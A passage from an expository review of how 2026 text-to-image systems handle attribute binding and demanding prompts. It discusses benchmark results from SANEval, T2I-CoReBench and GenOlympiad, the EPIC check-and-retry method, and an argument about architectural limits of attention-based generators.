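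Both repairs can fail while the system is producing the image, when it puts attributes on the wrong objects despite having most of what it needs to pair them correctly. Lian and colleagues' plans were perfect, yet a third of the images had the wrong attributes. SDXL became much better at drawing two objects and somewhat better at colouring one, but it still rarely coloured two correctly on GenEval.

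The two approaches may work best together. Yamaki and colleagues' prefix is an instruction added from outside the model, but it was most useful for the generator whose text encoder was a language model. A model that more reliably keeps each description with its object can also make better use of a plan, which matters for systems in which a language model writes the plan and checks the result.

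## The image systems of 2026 under demanding specifications

In March 2025, OpenAI said GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 objects in one picture. It demonstrated this with a prompt for 16 things in a four-by-four grid, including a blue star, a red triangle, a green square and an orange cat wearing a black baseball cap. A grid makes binding easier because each object has its own line in the prompt and its own cell in the picture. Layout planners have to add that separation themselves. OpenAI now labels the announcement outdated. Researchers have since tested the model, which developers know as GPT Image 1, on prompts without a grid.

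### From one object to fifteen

Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *SANEval*, tested six commercial generators on about 5,000 prompts that name between one and 15 objects. For "a red apple and a blue cup", the colour score would work as follows:

1. A language model reads the prompt and lists each object with its colour.
2. A detector looks for each object, also under related names. It would look for an albatross as a seabird too, for example.
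3. The program crops the image to the cup, and a vision–language model answers the question "What color is the cup?" The question doesn't mention blue, so it can't suggest the answer.
4. A language model rates how well the answer matches "blue", from 0 to 1. Turquoise gets partial credit, and a cup that the detector didn't find gets 0.
5. The image's score is the average over the requested objects.

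These are the scores for GPT Image 1:

| Objects in the prompt | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| 3–5 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 6–10 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| More than 10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The 0.62 for a single object is suspiciously low. With only one object, the model can't swap colours between objects, and GPT Image 1 is unlikely to have this much trouble colouring one thing. People who rated a small sample of its images for colour gave them the equivalent of 0.97, while the automatic score for all its colour prompts was 0.59. The automatic scoring must therefore be rejecting many images that people accept, possibly because the detector misses objects that are there. Pramanik and colleagues checked 24,012 detections by hand and found 96.6% correct, but that check couldn't reveal missed objects.

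Across 500 images from all six generators, the automatic scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with people's ratings, or 0.10 if the average ratings aren't rounded. GenEval and T2I-CompBench++ had correlations of about zero on the same images. Most of the images were good, which left less variation to predict, but the four raters agreed closely with one another, so the images did differ in ways a judge could detect.

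The decline from one object to more than ten may also be partly an artefact of the detector missing more objects in crowded pictures. Missed objects should lower all three scores by about the same proportion, but the colour score fell by 28%, texture by 26% and shape by 74%. They could therefore account for the fall in colour and texture, but probably not in shape. The comparison is rough because the three sets of prompts differ and only 150 of the 5,000 prompts, across all tasks, name more than ten objects.

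Comparisons between generators are safer because the same detector scored them all. Imagen 3.0 fell from 0.59 to 0.25 on colour, while Seedream 3.0 fell only from 0.63 to 0.52. Imagen 3.0 seems to have a real problem with crowded prompts, but the scores don't show whether it left objects out, gave them another object's colour or chose a colour that wasn't in the prompt.

### What the leading systems still miss

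*Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced T2I-CoReBench, a benchmark with even denser prompts. Some list about 25 objects, others about 20 properties of one subject or about 15 relations, and a judge model answers a separate yes-or-no question about each requirement. According to *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), GPT Image 1 scored 84.1% on the object prompts, 75.9% on the property prompts and 72.7% on the relation prompts.

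With 25 objects requested, 84% is about 21, so OpenAI's figure of 10 to 20 is plausible as a count of the objects that will appear. The property score is weaker evidence about binding because all the properties belong to one subject. A property could move between parts of that subject, such as from a hat to a coat, but not to a second subject. The scores also depend on the evaluation. Qwen-Image scored 79.6% on properties in the published results and 91.0% when *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* retested it with the same judge model.

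In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) gave four commercial systems the 48 hardest descriptions from a collection of photographs and classified the errors. Google's Nano Banana Pro and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 each missed an average of half a requirement per prompt. Nano Banana Pro's most common failures to follow the prompt were wrong counts (9) and wrong positions (7), and FLUX.2's were wrong counts (8) and missing elements (4). The error codes included one for a property on the wrong object, but it wasn't among the most frequent for any of the four systems.

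Binding errors still occur. Given a prompt describing three buildings, each with its own wall colour, lantern and balcony, Hunyuan 3.0 got the wall and window-frame colours of the right-hand building wrong. AI models wrote and applied all the criteria in this study without a human check, so the exact counts may be wrong.

The clearest sign of progress on binding is that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 correctly drew a prompt that *GenOlympiad*, a benchmark from October 2026, lists as too easy to include. Seedream failed on the same prompt, which describes a still life with a red cup, a blue book, a green ball, a yellow box, an orange bottle, a white bowl, a purple candle, a black phone, a pink eraser and a brown wooden block, and specifies their arrangement. The prompt asks for "exactly eight objects" but names ten, so "correctly" can't cover the total. This is only one prompt, but ten objects in ten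 colours offer many more chances for a swap than the apple and the cup, and GPT-Image-2 also had to get the positions right.

### Requirements that the prompt leaves unstated

Eight of T2I-CoReBench's 12 categories test whether a generator can infer what a picture should contain beyond what the prompt states. For example, if a prompt describes a fist squeezing a ripe tomato, the picture should show juice bursting out even though the prompt doesn't mention it. Li and colleagues tested 38 generators and found that they were improving at explicit requirements but lagged well behind on inferred ones.

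GenOlympiad tests this kind of difficulty with 801 prompts, such as one for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. Judging starts with easy questions, such as whether the top faces are visible, and an image that fails any of them gets a zero. A vision–language model then puts a box around each die and checks the boxes one by one, and a program counts them and adds up the numbers. An image gets strict credit only if both the count and the sum are right. On questions that need such visual evidence, the judge's answers matched people's 91.5% of the time, compared with 68.4% when it answered directly from the image.

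The table gives strict scores on all the prompts and on six of the nine categories. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are OpenAI language models, which here wrote programs that drew the pictures. Sol also rewrote prompts for GPT-Image-2.5.

| Prompts | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, rewritten by Sol | Sol, in code | Astra, in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine categories | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 40.5 |
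| Hidden computation | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 | 53.3 | 58.4 |
| Text | 41.5 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.4 |
| Quantity and precision | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 40.8 |
| Symbols, such as sheet music | 25.6 | 20.5 | 30.4 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Physical consistency | 13.1 | 8.1 | 25.0 | 27.7 | 25.6 |
| Space and 3D | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 28.2 | 26.7 |

The scores are low partly because GenOlympiad kept only prompts that gave trouble to a group of five generators, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2. The scores are also a poor measure of binding on its own, since most of the difficulty comes from counting, calculation, physics and knowledge of the world. GPT-Image-2 scored 10.2, although it managed the ten coloured objects. The benchmark measures how well systems follow demanding specifications in general, so a system could fail most of it without putting a colour on the wrong object.

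One of its prompts combines the two problems. It gives the results of a small football league: Swifts 1–1 Otters and Otters 2–0 Badgers. The Swifts wear yellow, the Otters green and the Badgers purple. By tradition, the captain of the bottom team must raise both arms in triumph while three substitutes of the top team hold their heads in their hands. The generator has to infer that the Badgers came bottom and the Otters top, then give each pose to players in the right shirts. Generators tend to show the winners celebrating, a prior override that affects poses.

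A language model can solve the first part before the image model starts. If it rewrites the prompt to say that the captain in purple raises both arms, the image model faces an ordinary binding problem in which its prior favors the wrong binding. Having Sol rewrite the prompts more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's score, with the biggest gain on hidden computation. PromptEnhancer, a smaller model made for rewriting prompts, left the score almost unchanged at 15.1. Rewording alone didn't help, so the benefit must come from working out the answer. GenOlympiad's instructions for creating prompts were meant to exclude tasks that a language model could solve by rewriting, evidently with limited success.

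### Pictures drawn in code

To draw the apple and the cup, a language model might write a program with two lines like these:

apple: circle, x = 180, colour = red

cup: rectangle, x = 350, colour = blue

Each object is a named item with its own properties, much like an object slot, so the red can't leak onto the cup when the browser draws the program. A count can be exact too, because a loop that runs 37 times draws 37 sweets. The language model still has to bind attributes correctly in text, and it could still write "blue" on the apple's line. But that error would be a single word in a known place, which is easy to find and correct.

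The results for Sol suggest that this structure accounts for only a small part of Astra's lead over every image generator. When Sol drew in code, it scored 22.6 points more than GPT-Image-2.5 did with the original prompts. When Sol instead rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the image generator's score rose by 18.1 points, about 80% of that difference. On hidden computation, GPT-Image-2.5 with Sol's rewritten prompts scored slightly higher than Sol did in code. *GenOlympiad* likewise attributes the coding models' advantage to reasoning.

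Code had a larger advantage on symbols (12 points) and on space and 3D (16 points), where exact placement matters. These differences are probably real, because on a second run of the whole test, GPT-Image-2.5's overall score changed by less than a point and no category score changed by more than seven. The coding models could also search the web, which would have helped with prompts that depend on facts.

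None of this isolates binding. Researchers could do so by comparing competing and matching colours, both in Sol's code and in an image generator. If named items prevent misbinding, competing colours should cause more binding errors only in the generator. Code also has a disadvantage for anyone who wants a photograph. On a ten-point scale for visual appeal, Sol and Astra both scored 4.61, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

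### Checking and trying again

An image generator can also get closer to a specification through repeated attempts, if something can tell which attempts succeeded. Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, built a system of this kind around FLUX.2 Klein, a fairly small open generator. For "three red cups to the left of four blue bowls", it would work as follows:

1. **List the requirements.** A vision–language model turns the prompt into separate checks: three cups, four bowls, cups red, bowls blue, cups to the left. The list stays fixed from then on, so a mistake about one image can't change what the system looks for in the next.
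2. **Rewrite the prompt.** The model prepares several versions that should all mean the same thing.
3. **Draw an image** from one of the versions.
4. **Check each requirement.** A detector counts the cups and bowls, and their outlines show which are on the left. For colour, another model compares the cropped region around each object with the requested description. Each check ends as satisfied, violated or uncertain.
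5. **Stop, edit or start again.** If every check is satisfied, the system returns the image. If a bowl has the wrong colour, it edits the image. If the cups are on the wrong side, it usually draws a new picture from another version of the prompt, because moving everything is harder than recolouring one thing.
6. **Repeat steps 4 and 5**, up to a limit of 32 images drawn or edited. If no image has passed by then, return the best one so far.

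The table shows geometric-mean scores on GenEval 2.

| Method | Score | Images drawn or edited per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 34.2 | 1 |
| Best of 32, chosen by a vision–language model | 41.6 | 32 |
| RAISE, which revises its checklist as it goes | 52.2 | 19.8 |
| EPIC | 71.5 | 13.6 |
| EPIC with a random choice of next step | 65.9 | 16.5 |
| EPIC without editing | 64.0 | 18.9 |
| EPIC with a vision–language model as the checker | 63.7 | 5.8 |
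| EPIC without rewritten prompts | 59.7 | 17.8 |

Generating more images helps little without a good way to judge them. Choosing the best of 32 images by one overall score gained only seven points, whereas EPIC without editing gained 30 from 19 images. The rule for choosing the next step matters less, since a random choice preserved most of the improvement. When a vision–language model checked the images, the system stopped after about six and scored lower, probably because the model accepted faulty images too easily.

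EPIC does most of its checking with different tools from the benchmark's judge, so its gain is more convincing than that of an agent like GenRevisit, which uses the judge's verdicts. But GenEval 2's templated prompts suit a system that works from a list of simple checks. On 600 prompts in natural language, EPIC met 83.3% of requirements and a single image met 81.1%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In a human study on DrawBench, another set of prompts, people didn't significantly prefer EPIC's images to those of any other method for quality or for matching the prompt.

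The first step, listing the prompt's requirements, may be part of the reason. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the lists and found them complete for 97.6% of GenEval 2's prompts but only 73.5% of DrawBench's. Some lists left requirements out and others bound them incorrectly. If a list gives the cup the apple's colour, the system will keep rejecting correct images until it gets one where the cup is the wrong colour.

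Sol also reviewed 1,000 individual checks. When the checker marked a requirement as satisfied, it was right 91.7% of the time, but it marked as satisfied only 61.8% of the requirements that images had met. For actions and roles, that figure was 36.7%.

If those rates applied to every requirement independently, a perfect image would pass only 15% of the time with four requirements and less than 1% of the time with ten. The system would reject good images and keep generating new ones until it reached its limit. An image that did pass all ten checks would have only a 42% chance of meeting all ten requirements. These figures are a rough guide, because real errors vary by type and tend to occur together, but they show why a checker that seems fairly accurate on single requirements can be poor at approving whole images. Mun and colleagues allow for this by letting a vision–language model overrule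 the checker in some cases when the same check keeps failing, but never for counts.

### Is there an architectural limit?

Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, argue that better versions of today's generators won't solve these problems. They concentrate on counting, spatial relations and negation, but they also include attribute binding among the abilities that break down when a prompt combines them. Their argument is roughly as follows:

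1. Requirements like "exactly three apples" or "no flowers" are discrete. An image meets them or it doesn't.
2. Attention mixes information using continuous weights. It has no counter and no explicit way to represent absence.
3. Training captions seldom teach these skills. Only about 0.4% of captions in COCO contain a negation, for example, and prompts that combine negation, counting and position are rarer still.
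4. When a requirement conflicts with what usually appears in pictures, the usual picture tends to win.
5. Requirements also interfere with one another, so a generator meets them all less often than its separate success rates would predict.
6. Larger models improve a little on single requirements but fail in the same way on combinations, so generators need an explicit symbolic mechanism.

For step 5, Vatsa and colleagues define a measure of interference. If F is the probability of meeting the whole prompt, then

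ρ = F / (F_count × F_position × F_negation)

A ρ of 1 means that the requirements fail independently, and a ρ below 1 indicates interference. In their illustrative example, each of three skills succeeds 70% of the time, so independence predicts that all three succeed together 34% of the time. With ρ at about 0.58, the generator succeeds only 20% of the time. On GenEval 2, the two leading generators did about as well as independence predicts on prompts with up to six requirements and fell below that prediction only on longer prompts, so interference is at most part of the problem.

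Vatsa and colleagues also point out that satisfying a set of spatial constraints is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This has little bearing on ordinary prompts, where the generators are failing on easy cases. A person or a short program can sketch a layout for "two stone motorcycles behind six green rabbits" in a few seconds.

The second step is harder to reconcile with the results for code. Language models also use continuous attention, yet they can write programs that place and count objects exactly, so attention alone doesn't rule out meeting discrete requirements. Vatsa and colleagues could fairly reply that a program is just the kind of symbolic mechanism they recommend, as is EPIC's list of requirements. Both results do support their remedy. But they also show that a model with continuous attention can create the symbols itself, which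 makes the flaw look less fundamental. The flaw may come from having to draw every object at once without a list to work from.

Vatsa and colleagues' evidence on scale comes from reports on DALL-E 3 (2023) and Stable Diffusion 3 (2024). Newer results are mixed. Sana, an open generator, comes in three sizes from 0.6 to 4.8 billion parameters, and all three scored between 1.0 and 1.4 on GenOlympiad. Size alone didn't help, though the test may be too hard to show a difference between them. Google's Nano Banana scored 5.5 and Nano Banana Pro 23.9, and neither was among the five generators used to select hard prompts. We can't tell how much of that gain came from scale, since the two models may differ in other ways.

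Attribute binding is the strongest evidence against a general limit. It requires a generator to satisfy several conditions together, and Vatsa and colleagues list it among the abilities they expect to break down. Yet FLUX.1, which still uses continuous attention throughout, avoids most of the colour errors that Stable Diffusion XL makes, and it does so without a symbolic mechanism.

The argument is stronger for exact quantities, because a language model can work out that a picture needs 37 sweets, but the generator still has to draw exactly that many. After Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 7% to 56% on hidden computation but only from 13% to 24% on exact quantities.
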